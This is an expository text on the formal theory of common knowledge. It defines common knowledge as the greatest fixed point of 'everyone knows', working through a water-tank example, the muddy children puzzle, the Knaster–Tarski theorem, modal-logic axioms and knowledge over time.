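Artemov also suggests that single models often give correct answers anyway because people reasoning about a model tend to use only the features that the description supports. Someone proving a theorem about all triangles likewise avoids relying on the angles of the one in the drawing. A person this careful who knew only how the two gauges work would not conclude that Ann knows what Bob knows at level 1.

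## How does common knowledge become a fixed point of a function on events?

In the six-state model of the tank, it is common knowledge how both gauges work. We can apply the event operators repeatedly to find the levels at which it is also common knowledge that the tank is not full.

Let G be a group of agents. The event that everyone in G knows A is the intersection of the events K_i(A) for the members of G:

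E_G(A) = ⋂ K_i(A), over all i in G

The result is an event, so we can apply E_G to it again. E_G²(A) is the event that everyone knows that everyone knows A, and E_Gⁿ(A) is the result of applying E_G n times. Common knowledge of A is the event that holds when all of these hold:

C_G(A) = E_G(A) ∩ E_G²(A) ∩ E_G³(A) ∩ …

In their 2013 paper, Gonczarowski and Moses credit the philosopher David Lewis with the notion of common knowledge and cite a 1969 paper by M. F. Friedell for this way of defining it.

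Aumann described common knowledge in 1976 with alternating chains, in which person 1 knows that 2 knows that 1 knows the event, and so on. For two people, this gives the same event as iterating E_G. Since each K_i preserves intersections, E_G²(A) is the intersection of K_i(K_j(A)) over every choice of i and j, and E_Gⁿ(A) is likewise the intersection over all strings of n names. If a name appears twice in a row, we can drop one occurrence, because K_i(K_i(A)) = K_i(A). Dropping all such repeats leaves a shorter alternating string, which follows from a longer alternating one by the truth axiom. So of the 2ⁿ strings for Ann and Bob, only the two that alternate fully matter.

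### The sequence for the tank

Let G consist of Ann and Bob, and let A = {0, 1, 2, 3, 4} be the event that the tank is not full. Starting from A, each row of the table applies both agents' operators to the last entry of the row above.

| n | Ann's operator gives | Bob's operator gives | E_Gⁿ(A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {0, 1, 2, 3, 4} | {0, 1, 2, 3} | {0, 1, 2, 3} |
| 2 | {0, 1, 2} | {0, 1, 2, 3} | {0, 1, 2} |
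| 3 | {0, 1, 2} | {0, 1} | {0, 1} |
| 4 | {0} | {0, 1} | {0} |
| 5 | {0} | {0} | {0} |

Once two successive entries in the last column are equal, all later entries are the same, so C_G(A) = {0}. The fact that the tank is not full is common knowledge only when the tank is empty.

Level 1 belongs to the first three events but not to the fourth. At level 1, both know that the tank is not full, both know that both know it, and both know that as well. But Ann cannot rule out level 2. At level 2, Bob could not rule out level 3; at level 3, Ann could not rule out level 4; and at level 4, Bob could not rule out level 5, where the tank is full. Fourth-order mutual knowledge therefore fails at level 1.

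*A Model for Knowledge* turns this into a general rule. There is a step from s to t when some member of G cannot tell s from t. Then s is in E_Gⁿ(A) exactly when every state reachable from s in n steps is in A. For n = 1 this is the definition of E_G. If the rule holds for n, it also holds for n + 1, because s is in E_G(E_Gⁿ(A)) exactly when every state one step from s is in E_Gⁿ(A), that is, when every state n further steps away is in A. If a tank with the same pattern of gauges is full at level 100, level 1 is 99 steps from full, so at level 1 there are 98 levels of mutual knowledge but no 99th.

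The muddy children puzzle shows that such differences can matter. The event is that at least one child is muddy. In the usual structure each step changes one child's forehead, so if k children are muddy, the all-clean state is k steps away, and the children have k − 1 levels of mutual knowledge of the event. Their father then announces that at least one of them is muddy, and repeatedly asks whether anyone can prove that they are muddy. The muddy children can all answer yes the kth time he asks. Halpern and Moses point out that k levels of mutual knowledge are enough for this and k − 1 are not. When k is at least 2, every child already knows what the father announces, but without the announcement no child would ever work out the answer. It also wouldn't help if he told each child this in private, without the others noticing.

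### "Everyone knows" is not a knowledge operator

E_G inherits the truth axiom, monotonicity and the preservation of intersections from the individual K_i. But Gonczarowski (2012), in *Timely Coordination in a Multi-Agent System*, points out that E_G is not idempotent, meaning that applying it twice can give a different result from applying it once. In the tank, E_G(A) is {0, 1, 2, 3} and E_G²(A) is {0, 1, 2}.

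Aumann's three axioms imply positive introspection, which E_G lacks, so E_G must violate one of them, and it can only be negative introspection. At level 4, not everyone knows A, because Bob does not. Ann does not know this, because she cannot rule out level 3, where everyone would know A. Therefore, no single partition could produce E_G.

If all members of G have the same partition, E_G is the same function as each member's K_i, and applying it once is enough to give common knowledge. Halpern and Moses give the example of processors that share a memory and whose knowledge depends only on that memory's contents.

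### From an endless list to an equation

*A Model for Knowledge* describes the father's announcement as putting the children in a situation where every child knows both that someone is muddy and that they are all in this situation. If A is the event announced and x is the event that the situation obtains, then x ⊆ E_G(A ∩ x). This circular condition, with x on both sides, replaces the infinite list of levels of knowledge, which nobody who hears an announcement goes through.

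Common knowledge itself satisfies the corresponding equation,

x = E_G(A ∩ x),

as we shall prove. In other words, it is a fixed point of the function f(x) = E_G(A ∩ x). According to Gonczarowski and Moses, Jon Barwise, following Gilbert Harman, defined common knowledge as a fixed point in this way.

A fixed-point equation can hold between events because a function on events can return the event it was given, as K_Ann does with A. An operator on sentences always makes the sentence longer, so no formula solves the equation literally, and a logician has to extend the language to express the solution. The infinite intersection that defines C_G(A) is an ordinary set of states, but the corresponding infinite conjunction is not a formula, because formulas are finite.

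One of two "equivalent" definitions can be easier to use because the translation turns every formula into an event, but some events have no corresponding formula.

To show that a solution exists, we use the fact that the collection of all events is a complete lattice. A lattice is an ordered collection in which any two members have a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound. It is complete if the same is true of any set of members, finite or infinite. The subsets of S, ordered by inclusion, form a complete lattice because the union of any set of events is the smallest event that includes them all, and their intersection is the largest event that lies inside them all.

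The whole numbers 0, 1, 2, … in their usual order form a lattice, but not a complete one, since the set of all of them has no upper bound. The function that adds 1 preserves their order and has no fixed point. On a complete lattice, every order-preserving function from the lattice to itself has a fixed point.

### The Knaster–Tarski theorem

Let f be a monotone function from events to events. By the theorem, the union U of all events x with x ⊆ f(x) is the greatest fixed point of f.

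1. **U ⊆ f(U).** Take any x with x ⊆ f(x). Since x ⊆ U, monotonicity gives f(x) ⊆ f(U), so x ⊆ f(U). This holds for every x in the union, so the whole union lies inside f(U).
2. **f(U) ⊆ U.** Apply f to both sides of step 1. By monotonicity, f(U) ⊆ f(f(U)). So f(U) is itself one of the events x with x ⊆ f(x), and U includes all of those.
3. **Every fixed point lies inside U.** If f(x) = x, then x ⊆ f(x), so x is one of the events in the union.

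Steps 1 and 2 give f(U) = U. The proof doesn't depend on the number of states, so it holds for infinitely many states as well as for six. It also doesn't require a description of the events in the union.

PlanetMath's *Tarski-Knaster theorem* traces the theorem for sets to a 1928 paper by Bronisław Knaster. Tarski (1955) proved the theorem for every complete lattice in *A Lattice-Theoretical Fixpoint Theorem and Its Applications*. He also asked whether completeness is necessary. Davis (1955) showed that it is in *A Characterization of Complete Lattices*, published in the same journal issue: if every order-preserving function on a lattice has a fixed point, the lattice is complete.

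Without monotonicity, a function on events may have no fixed point. Suppose we look for an event x that holds exactly when Bob does not know it, so that x = S − K_Bob(x). The function on the right is not monotone, because taking complements reverses inclusions. Any solution would have the form "Bob does not know such-and-such", and such events are self-evident to Bob, so K_Bob(x) = x. But then x = S − x, which is impossible because no event is its own complement, so no such x exists.

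### Why we want the greatest fixed point

The function f(x) = E_G(A ∩ x) is monotone because if x ⊆ y, then A ∩ x ⊆ A ∩ y, and E_G preserves this inclusion. By the theorem, f therefore has a greatest fixed point.

In the tank, f has two fixed points, ∅ and {0}. Since {0} is a cell for both Ann and Bob, f({0}) = E_G({0}) = {0}. Nobody can know an event that never holds, so f(∅) = E_G(∅) = ∅.

The same calculation makes ∅ a fixed point whatever A is and whoever belongs to G. The equation x = E_G(A ∩ x) therefore does not define common knowledge by itself, since it would still hold if we set C_G(A) = ∅ for every A, which would mean that nothing is ever common knowledge. The least fixed point is always ∅, so it carries no information, and the greatest one is the candidate for C_G(A).

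The proof of the theorem also yields a convenient method, the **induction rule**. If the greatest fixed point is C_G(A), as the next proof shows, then:

if x ⊆ E_G(A ∩ x), then x ⊆ C_G(A).

To show that A is common knowledge at a state, it is enough to find an event x that contains the state and is such that, whenever x holds, everyone knows both A and x. This is enough because x is then one of the events whose union is the greatest fixed point.

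For example, suppose we install a lamp that lights up when the level is at most 2, and that Ann and Bob can both see it. Ann's cells don't change, because her gauge already separates 2 from 3. Bob's cell {2, 3} splits into {2} and {3}. Let x be the event that the lamp is on, {0, 1, 2}. Both agents know x whenever it holds, and x lies inside A, so E_G(A ∩ x) = E_G(x) = x. By the induction rule, it is now common knowledge at levels 0, 1 and 2 that the tank is not full. At level 1, neither of them learns anything new about the level from the lamp, since Bob could already identify it and Ann still cannot tell 1 from 2, but the lamp turns three levels of mutual knowledge into infinitely many.

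Because E_G satisfies the truth axiom, E_G(A ∩ x) always lies inside x. Any x with x ⊆ E_G(A ∩ x) is therefore a fixed point, which makes the union in the theorem simpler here than in general. The theorem also covers functions f for which x ⊆ f(x) can hold without equality.

### Four descriptions of the same event

Two further descriptions of common knowledge of A need no iteration, and they give the same event as the infinite intersection and the greatest fixed point. The first is the largest event inside A that is self-evident to every member of G. Aumann's 1999 paper states this as a theorem, and Gonczarowski, who calls such events "local" to an agent, treats it as a rephrasing of Aumann's definition. The second uses a single partition for the whole group.

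**The greatest fixed point is the largest self-evident event inside A.** This is because the fixed points of f are exactly the events inside A that are self-evident to everyone in G. Suppose x = E_G(A ∩ x). By truth, x ⊆ A ∩ x, so x lies inside A, A ∩ x = x, and therefore x = E_G(x). Since E_G(x) ⊆ K_i(x) ⊆ x for each member i, K_i(x) = x, which means that x is self-evident to i. Conversely, if x lies inside A and is self-evident to everyone in G, then E_G(A ∩ x) = E_G(x) = x.

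**The infinite intersection is the same event.** Let L be the largest event inside A that is self-evident to everyone, and let I be the infinite intersection. Since L ⊆ A, applying E_G n times to both sides gives E_Gⁿ(L) ⊆ E_Gⁿ(A). The left side equals L, so L lies inside every E_Gⁿ(A) and therefore inside I.

For the other direction, we need to know what E_G does to I:

- E_G(I) = E_G(E_G(A) ∩ E_G²(A) ∩ E_G³(A) ∩ …)
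- = E_G²(A) ∩ E_G³(A) ∩ E_G⁴(A) ∩ …, because E_G preserves infinite intersections
- = I, because E_G²(A) ⊆ E_G(A), so leaving out E_G(A) makes no difference.

Because E_G(I) = I, the event I is self-evident to every member of G, as before. It lies inside A by the truth property. L is the largest event with these properties, so I ⊆ L.

**The partition test gives this event as well.** One partition is coarser than another, and the second finer than the first, if each cell of the first is a union of cells of the second. Every partition is therefore both coarser and finer than itself. The meet of the agents' partitions is the finest partition that is coarser than all of them. Π_G(s) denotes the cell of the meet that contains s.

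We construct the meet by putting two states in the same cell when a chain of steps leads from one to the other, where each step stays within a cell of some member of G. We can stay put, reverse a chain or join two chains, so being linked by a chain is an equivalence relation. Its partition is coarser than each member's. Any partition coarser than every member's must keep both ends of each step in one cell, and therefore the whole chain, so ours is the finest such partition.

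If an event is a union of cells of the meet, it is also a union of each agent's cells, and hence self-evident to everyone. In the other direction, suppose that x is self-evident to everyone and contains s. A step from s stays within some agent's cell, and x includes that whole cell, so the step cannot leave x. Neither can the next one, so Π_G(s) lies inside x. The events that are self-evident to everyone are therefore exactly the unions of cells of the meet, and the largest one inside A is

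{s ∈ S : Π_G(s) ⊆ A}.

In the tank, the steps between levels 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 join these levels into one cell, and level 0 stands alone, so the meet has the cells {0} and {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}. Only {0} lies inside A, so the event that A is common knowledge is again {0}.

As *A Model for Knowledge* notes, checking whether A is common knowledge at a state then only requires checking whether one set is contained in another. Aumann's 1976 paper used this test as its formal definition and gave the endless list as an explanation in words.

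### What the meet tells us about common knowledge

The last formula has the form of Aumann's definition of K_i, with Π_G in place of Π_i. So C_G, unlike E_G, is a knowledge operator, and it satisfies truth, monotonicity and negative introspection. By negative introspection, if A is not common knowledge, then it is common knowledge that A is not common knowledge.

*A Model for Knowledge* describes common knowledge as what "any fool" knows. In the tank example, the fool has a gauge that shows only whether the tank is empty. When it is empty, the fool knows that it is not full. At any other level, the fool cannot tell whether it is full, though Ann and Bob may both know that it is not.

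Adding members to a group can only make the meet coarser, and so reduce what is common knowledge. If we add a third person who has no information about the level, the meet has a single cell, S, and only S is common knowledge among the three. S is a cell or a union of cells in every partition, so C_G(S) = S for any group, which means that whatever is true at every state of a model is common knowledge at every state.

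Gonczarowski adds that C_G is the greatest idempotent operator that never exceeds E_G. To see why, suppose that J is an operator with J(J(A)) = J(A) and J(A) ⊆ E_G(A) for every event A. Then

J(A) = J(J(A)) ⊆ E_G(J(A)) ⊆ J(A),

so E_G leaves J(A) unchanged, and J(A) is self-evident to everyone. It also lies inside E_G(A), and so inside A. Therefore J(A) ⊆ C_G(A). Common knowledge is, in this sense, the smallest strengthening of "everyone knows" that we can apply twice without losing anything.

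Describing common knowledge in terms of self-evident events also shows what a group can do with it. Suppose that Ann and Bob each have a switch, that either both or neither must press, and that they must never press when the tank is full. Each can see only their own gauge. The event that Ann presses must be a union of her cells, and the event that Bob presses must be a union of his. These must be the same event, so that event is self-evident to both, and it must lie inside A. They can agree to press at level 0 or never to press. At level 3 each of them knows that pressing would be safe, but no rule they can follow lets them press there.

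### Why countably many steps are enough

The Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees a greatest fixed point but gives no procedure for reaching it, since the union in the proof runs over all events that pass the test. The infinite intersection gives a procedure, which starts with S and applies f repeatedly. The first result is f(S) = E_G(A). The second is E_G(A ∩ E_G(A)), which equals E_G²(A) because E_G(A) lies inside A. In the same way, the nth result is E_Gⁿ(A).

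With finitely many states the procedure must end, because each result either equals the one before or has lost at least one state. With infinitely many states it may never end. Suppose a bottomless tank has its water level at a distance d below full, where d is 0, 1, 2 and so on. Let Ann's cells be {0}, {1, 2}, {3, 4} and so on, and Bob's {0, 1}, {2, 3}, {4, 5} and so on. Let A be the event that d is at least 1. Level d is d steps from full, so E_Gⁿ(A) is the event that d is greater than n. Each of these events is nonempty and smaller than the one before. Their intersection is empty because every d is excluded at some stage, so it is never common knowledge that the tank is not full, however low the water is.

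Here the fixed point appears only after infinitely many steps. It appears then because we can take E_G inside the infinite intersection, as in the second line of the calculation of E_G(I). If E_G preserved only finite intersections, we could not do this, and E_G(I) might be smaller than I. Everyone could then know an event to every finite depth without everyone knowing that they do. Knowledge defined by cells excludes this, because any chain of steps from s to a state outside A has some finite length n, so the nth level of knowledge of A already fails at s.

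Halpern and Moses state the general condition. A function f is downward continuous if, for every sequence of events A₁ ⊇ A₂ ⊇ A₃ ⊇ …, applying f to the intersection gives the intersection of the results. If f is also monotone, its greatest fixed point is S ∩ f(S) ∩ f(f(S)) ∩ …, by the argument we used for E_G. A monotone function that is not downward continuous still has a greatest fixed point, but the iteration may have to continue from the infinite intersection to reach it. Cousot and Cousot (1979) continue the iteration in this way for monotone functions on any complete lattice in *Constructive Versions of Tarski's Fixed Point Theorems*.

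Countability also matters when events are assigned probabilities. Probability theory often admits only some subsets of S as events, and requires this family to be closed under complements and countable unions, but not under arbitrary unions. Gonczarowski can admit every subset because he assigns no probabilities. With a restricted family, the union in the Knaster–Tarski proof could run over uncountably many events and fall outside the family. The intersection of the events E_Gⁿ(A) involves only countably many events, so it stays in the family as long as each K_i maps members of the family to members of the family.

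## What must modal logic add to state the same fixed points?

With events, common knowledge of A is the greatest solution of x = E_G(A ∩ x). Let e_G φ abbreviate the conjunction of k_i φ for all members i of G, with a small letter because it applies to formulas. The logician's counterpart of the equation is then

χ ↔ e_G(φ ∧ χ),

where ↔ means "if and only if" and the unknown χ has to be a formula. The contradiction p ∧ ¬p always solves it, but its truth set is ∅, the least fixed point, and we want a formula for the greatest.

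In the six-level tank, level 0 is the only level at which the group has fourth-order mutual knowledge that the tank is not full, so the formula e_G⁴ p has the truth set {0}, which is C_G(A). But in a tank that is full at level 100, e_G⁴ p is also true at level 1, where p is not common knowledge. The formula therefore doesn't define common knowledge, because a definition needs a single formula that works in every structure.

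### Why no formula built from the k_i will do

The proof uses the compactness of S5, which means that if every finite part of a set of formulas is satisfiable, then all the formulas in the set are true together at some state of some structure. Compactness follows from the completeness proof. Each finite part is satisfiable and therefore consistent, so the whole set is consistent by definition. We can enlarge it to a maximal consistent set, which is a state where all its members are true.

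Let G consist of Ann and Bob. Suppose some formula γ, built from basic sentences with "not", "and" and the k_i, is true in every structure exactly where p is common knowledge in G.

1. Take the infinite set containing ¬γ, e_G p, e_G² p, e_G³ p and so on.
2. Any finite part of this set goes up to some level n of mutual knowledge. Take a tank with the usual pattern of gauges that is full at level n + 2. Level 1 is n + 1 steps from full, so all the formulas up to e_Gⁿ p are true there. But a chain of steps does lead to the full tank, so p is not common knowledge at level 1, and ¬γ is true there too.
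3. Every finite part is therefore satisfiable. By compactness, the whole set is true at some state of some structure.
4. At that state every level of mutual knowledge holds, so p is common knowledge and γ is true. But ¬γ is also true there, which is impossible.

Quantifying over states would not help, because first-order logic is also compact and the same argument applies. *Completeness and Complexity* points out that the translation of k_i φ into first-order logic cannot be extended to common knowledge.

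*An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief* gives a different proof, based on the depth of a formula, which is the largest number of knowledge operators nested inside one another. Each operator reaches one step further from the starting state, so a formula of depth d depends only on states within d steps. We can compare the tank that is full at level 100 with a copy whose rim is higher, so that level 100 no longer counts as full and p is true at every level. At level 1, p is common knowledge in the copy but not in the original. The tanks differ only at level 100, which is 99 steps away, so every formula of depth 98 or less has the same truth value at level 1 in both. The same argument covers deeper formulas if the tank is taller.

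This second proof establishes slightly more. All its tanks are finite, so no formula would work even if we considered only finite structures. The compactness proof doesn't rule out a formula that works on all finite structures, because the structure in step 3 may be infinite.

### Infinitely long formulas

The most direct addition is infinite conjunction, which lets us write common knowledge of φ as e_G φ ∧ e_G² φ ∧ e_G³ φ ∧ …. Such a conjunction is true at a state when all its conjuncts are, so its truth set is the infinite intersection that defines C_G(⟦φ⟧). Halpern and Moses leave infinite conjunctions out of their language but remark that adding them would be easy. Tanaka (2024), in *Models for Common Knowledge Logic*, credits Kaneko and Nagashima with introducing a logic of this kind for problems in game theory.

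The drawback is that formulas are no longer finite strings that someone could write down or give to a program. If every infinite list of formulas has a conjunction, there are also uncountably many formulas.

One compromise keeps the formulas finite and lets only the proofs be infinite. The language gets a single new symbol, c_G, for common knowledge, and a rule with infinitely many premises: from ψ → φ, ψ → e_G φ, ψ → e_G² φ and so on, infer ψ → c_G φ. (The full rule, which Tanaka sets out, also allows these formulas to stand inside other knowledge operators.)

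*A First-Order Logic for Reasoning about Knowledge and Probability* (2019) also uses finite formulas and infinite proofs, and explains why one might want infinite proofs. A system is strongly complete if it can prove whatever follows from any set of premises, even an infinite one. No system with finite proofs is strongly complete for common knowledge. The formula c_G p follows from the infinite set of premises e_G p, e_G² p, e_G³ p and so on, but a finite proof uses only finitely many of them, and the long tanks show that c_G p does not follow from those.

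### A new symbol with two principles

If we only want to prove valid formulas, finite proofs are enough. We again add the symbol c_G, and make c_G φ true at s when φ is true at every state that a chain of steps by members of G can reach from s. Then ⟦c_G φ⟧ = C_G(⟦φ⟧), which extends the translation theorem by one clause. *Completeness and Complexity* adds two principles to S5, along with the definition of e_G:

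- **Fixed-Point Axiom:** c_G φ → e_G(φ ∧ c_G φ).
- **Induction Rule:** from ψ → e_G(φ ∧ ψ), infer ψ → c_G φ.

Let f(x) = E_G(A ∩ x), where A = ⟦φ⟧. The axiom implies that C_G(A) satisfies x ⊆ f(x), and the rule implies that every event that satisfies this condition and is expressed by a formula is a subset of C_G(A). The axiom only needs to be a one-way implication, because the truth axiom already gives the converse, e_G(φ ∧ c_G φ) → c_G φ.

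The Induction Rule resembles knowledge generalization in that it preserves validity but not truth at a single state. Its premise must therefore be a theorem. Recall the lamp that lights up when the level is at most 2, and let q be "the lamp is on". The formula q → e_G(p ∧ q) is true at every level of that tank, but it is not a theorem, since it depends on how the lamp works. To reason about the lamp inside the logic, we can assume that its workings are common knowledge and use a formula that Meyer and van der Hoek adopted as an axiom in place of the rule:

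c_G(φ → e_G φ) → (φ → c_G φ).

If φ is p ∧ q, this formula lets us infer, from the fact that the lamp is on and common knowledge of how it works, common knowledge that the tank is not full. We can derive the formula from the two principles. Let χ be φ ∧ c_G(φ → e_G φ).

1. χ → e_G φ (what is common knowledge is true)
2. χ → e_G c_G(φ → e_G φ) (Fixed-Point Axiom)
3. χ → e_G(φ ∧ χ) (from 1 and 2)
4. χ → c_G φ (from 3, by the Induction Rule)

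Line 4 is the Meyer–van der Hoek axiom with its two conditions joined by "and". Lescanne (2007), in *Common knowledge logic in a higher order proof assistant*, gives a similar derivation and also shows that an induction rule can be derived from the axiom.

Lescanne's pair of principles uses φ ∧ e_G x where the textbook has e_G(φ ∧ x). Given the truth axiom, the two versions are equivalent for any group with members. They differ for the empty group, where e_G of any statement is true because no member can fail to know it. The textbook's version then makes every statement common knowledge, including false ones, whereas Lescanne's makes c_G φ equivalent to φ. Lescanne needs the empty group because he defines e_G and c_G by starting with no agents and adding them one at a time.

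### Are the two principles enough?

*Completeness and Complexity* proves that every valid formula of the language with c_G is a theorem of the extended system. The earlier completeness proof would fail here because it used all maximal consistent sets as states. The set containing ¬c_G p, e_G p, e_G² p and so on is consistent, since the long tanks satisfy each finite part of it. Some maximal consistent set therefore contains all these formulas, and c_G p would be true at that state even though the set contains ¬c_G p.

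The new proof works with finitely many formulas: the parts of the formula under test, a few related ones, and their negations. This leaves finitely many states, each of which a finite conjunction can describe. To show that c_G φ belongs to every state where it is true, let ψ be the disjunction of the descriptions of those states. The axioms yield ψ → e_G(φ ∧ ψ), and the Induction Rule then gives ψ → c_G φ.

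The textbook calls it somewhat surprising that finitely many principles can capture an infinite conjunction, and suggests that the fixed-point description of common knowledge is "somehow more fundamental" than the endless list. That conclusion is fair for this language but does not extend to richer ones. *A First-Order Logic for Reasoning about Knowledge and Probability* reports that no algorithm can list all the valid formulas once we add quantifiers over objects. No finite set of axioms with finite proofs can therefore yield them all. Tanaka reports that the system with the Meyer–van der Hoek axiom becomes incomplete when extended in this way, while the one that uses the endless list as infinitely many premises stays complete and so proves more.

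Tanaka shows that an operator can satisfy all the axioms for c_G without being the infinite intersection of the levels of mutual knowledge. This can happen when only some sets of states count as events, as is common in probability theory. In Tanaka's example, the events are the finite sets of whole numbers and the sets that leave out only finitely many. Each level of mutual knowledge is an event, but the intersection of all the levels may not be. The axioms do guarantee that the operator is this intersection if the family of events contains all countable intersections of its members and the knowledge operators preserve them. Both conditions hold when every set of states is an event and knowledge is defined by cells.

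### An operator for greatest fixed points

Halpern and Moses, following Kozen, add something more general in an appendix to their 1990 paper. Their language has a variable X, which can stand wherever a basic sentence can, and an operator νX (ν is the Greek letter nu). The formula νX.φ means "the greatest fixed point of φ with respect to X". Common knowledge of φ becomes

νX.e_G(φ ∧ X),

which is a finite string.

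A formula that contains X has no truth value until we choose an event for X to stand for. It therefore represents a function from events to events. Write ⟦φ⟧(x) for the event that φ is true when X stands for the event x:

- ⟦X⟧(x) = x
- ⟦p⟧(x) = ⟦p⟧, whatever x is
- ⟦¬φ⟧(x) = S − ⟦φ⟧(x)
- ⟦φ ∧ ψ⟧(x) = ⟦φ⟧(x) ∩ ⟦ψ⟧(x)
- ⟦k_i φ⟧(x) = K_i(⟦φ⟧(x))
- ⟦νX.φ⟧(x) = the union of all events y with ⟦φ⟧(y) = y

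We already used the middle four clauses to translate formulas into events. In the tank example, the formula e_G(p ∧ X) represents the function that takes x to E_G(A ∩ x), so νX.e_G(p ∧ X) is true exactly at level 0.

The logician now uses Aumann's approach. X ranges over all sets of states, including those that no formula defines, and the knowledge operator acts on these sets as K_i does.

The Fixed-Point Axiom and Induction Rule are special cases of two general principles. In both, φ[ψ] is the result of putting ψ in place of every free X in φ, where "free" means not already governed by another νX:

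- νX.φ ↔ φ[νX.φ].
- From ψ → φ[ψ], infer ψ → νX.φ.

We can therefore define other notions in the same way, without a new symbol and axioms for each. For example, νX.(p ∧ k_Ann k_Bob X) expresses the endless chain "p, Ann knows that Bob knows p, Ann knows that Bob knows that Ann knows that Bob knows p", and so on. In S5 this formula has the same truth set as common knowledge of p between the two. The operator also gives the greatest fixed point when a function is monotone but not downward continuous, where the infinite conjunction may not be a fixed point.

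### Why X needs an even number of negations

Halpern and Moses allow νX.φ only if every free X in φ is under an even number of negation signs. Intersection and K_i preserve inclusions between events, and complement reverses them, so an even number of complements preserves them. The formula φ therefore represents a monotone function in every structure, and this function has a greatest fixed point by the Knaster–Tarski theorem.

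The formula νX.¬kX breaks the rule because its X is under one negation sign. The expression ¬kX represents the function f(x) = S − K(x), which, as we saw with Bob, has no fixed point. For example, if a single cell contains all the states, f takes S to ∅ and every other event to S.

If we ignored the rule and applied the clause for νX to νX.¬kX, we would get the union of no events, which is ∅. The formula νX.¬kX would then be false at every state, and ¬k(νX.¬kX) would be true at every state. This would violate the first general principle, under which the two formulas are equivalent.

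We have to count the negations after writing out all abbreviations. The rule allows ¬k¬X, "the agent considers X possible", because X stands under two negations, an even number. It doesn't allow X → kp, which is short for ¬X ∨ kp, because there X stands under one.

The rule is stricter than necessary. It excludes X ∧ ¬X because the second X is negated, even though the formula represents a monotone function, the one that takes every event to ∅. But we can check whether a formula satisfies the rule by counting symbols, without considering any particular structure.

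### Is common knowledge a least or a greatest solution?

Lescanne calls common knowledge the "least" solution of x ↔ φ ∧ e_G x because he uses the opposite order from the one above. He counts a statement ψ as less than ρ when ρ implies ψ. Every solution implies c_G φ, so c_G φ is the least in his order and the greatest when we order events by inclusion, as Halpern and Moses do. "Weakest" would be a safer word, since it means the same under either convention.

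The absence of common knowledge, however, is a least fixed point in the usual order. The formula ¬c_G p is the least solution of x ↔ ¬e_G(p ∧ ¬x). In the tank, starting with ∅ and repeatedly applying the function on the right gives {4, 5}, {3, 4, 5}, {2, 3, 4, 5} and {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}, after which the result no longer changes. This last event is the complement of {0}. In general, the least fixed point of φ is ¬νX.¬φ[¬X], so a language with νX needs no second operator for least fixed points.

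### Are fixed points easier with events?

Gonczarowski and Moses chose to work with events in 2013 because doing so "facilitates the formulation of fixed points". Gonczarowski's thesis the year before made a more modest claim, that the two treatments are "analogous" and the one with events is "somewhat more concise" for his purposes.

The formula νX.e_G(φ ∧ X) and the phrase "the greatest fixed point of the function x ↦ E_G(A ∩ x)" are almost the same definition, so compared with a logic that contains νX, events save only the setup. An economist needs only a monotone function and a theorem about sets, whereas a logician must first add a variable, an operator, a truth clause and a rule about negations, and then use the same theorem to show that the operator is well defined, though this has to be done only once.

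A logic that has only the k_i cannot define common knowledge. Adding the symbol c_G therefore increases its expressive power, while adding e_G does not, since we can always replace e_G with a conjunction of k_i's.

Even with νX, modal logic cannot express some fixed points. In the seven-state tank, where neither gauge registers the drain, the function x ↦ x ∩ {0a} has the greatest fixed point {0a}, which no formula expresses. Since the structure is finite, we can find the truth set of any νX.φ by starting with S and applying φ's function repeatedly, and every result contains either both 0a and 0b or neither.

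The extra preparation gives the logician a definition that carries over between structures. The formula c_G p means the same in the six-level tank, the hundred-level tank and the bottomless one. Validity is still decidable with c_G in the language, though it is harder to test in the worst case. *Completeness and Complexity* shows that every satisfiable formula is still true somewhere in a finite structure. Checking a given formula in a given finite structure still takes polynomial time.

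Formal proofs also make it easier to see where an assumption enters. Lescanne worked through the muddy children puzzle in Coq, a program that checks proofs. In the main step, if it is common knowledge that at least m children are muddy, and everyone knows that the number is not exactly m, then it becomes common knowledge that at least m + 1 are. This step assumes that when nobody steps forward, each child knows that all the others have also ruled out m. Lescanne first made this assumption an axiom, and later replaced the axiom with the premise that the children have common knowledge of it. He preferred to treat the assumption as a rule of the game that the children have agreed on, rather than as a fixed principle of the logic.

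## What does the event definition gain when agents act over time?

The six states of the tank describe a single moment. If water flows in and Ann and Bob send each other messages, what they know changes from minute to minute, so a state has to specify the time as well as the level.

### Runs, points and local states

A run is a complete history that specifies the situation of every agent, and of everything around them, at times 0, 1, 2 and so on. A point is a pair (r, t) of a run r and a time t. Points now serve as the states, so an event is a set of points.

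At each point, agent i is in a local state r_i(t), which contains all the information that i has there. Two points look the same to i when the local states are equal:

(r, t) ∼_i (r′, t′) exactly when r_i(t) = r′_i(t′).

This is an equivalence relation, just as it was for gauge readings, so its cells partition the points, and Aumann's definition becomes

K_i(A) = {(r, t) : (r′, t′) ∈ A whenever r′_i(t′) = r_i(t)}.

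All his axioms still hold, and the logic is still S5. (In their 2013 paper, Gonczarowski and Moses print r′_i(t) where the formula needs r′_i(t′). Read literally, that would leave t′ unrestricted, so an agent could know only what holds at every time of a run. Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1996), in *Common knowledge revisited*, have the correct condition.)

The times t and t′ can differ, because an agent without a clock may not know what time it is. An agent's knowledge also depends on how much its local state retains. Suppose the tank starts empty and its level never rises by more than one a minute. If Ann's local state is only her current reading, a reading of "low" leaves levels 1 and 2 both possible, as before. If it includes all her past readings, then when the reading changes from "empty" to "low" she knows that the level is 1, though a minute later she may again be unsure whether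 it is 1 or 2.

### Why common knowledge arises for everyone at once

Suppose Bob is away from the tank and learns about it only from Ann. When her gauge first shows "full", which could happen at any minute, she sends him a message that does not mention the time. The message always arrives, either at once or after one minute. Ann and Bob both have accurate clocks, and they know all of this. Let A be the event that Ann has sent the message.

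If she sends it at minute 10 and it arrives at once, both know A at minute 10. But Ann can't rule out that the message is still on its way. At minute 11 she knows that Bob has it. She doesn't know whether he got it at 10 or at 11, though, and if he got it at 11, he would think that she might have sent it at 11. In that case she would not yet know that he had it. Each further minute adds one more "Ann knows that Bob knows", which is two levels of mutual knowledge:

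| Minutes since Ann sent the message | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels of mutual knowledge if it arrived at once | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Levels if it took a minute | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

A chain of steps always leads to a point where Ann has sent nothing, so A never becomes common knowledge. Halpern and Moses, who introduced this kind of example, point out that A could become common knowledge despite a delay. If every message took exactly one minute, A would be common knowledge a minute after Ann sent her message. With the uncertain delay, A would also become common knowledge if Ann wrote the sending time on the message.

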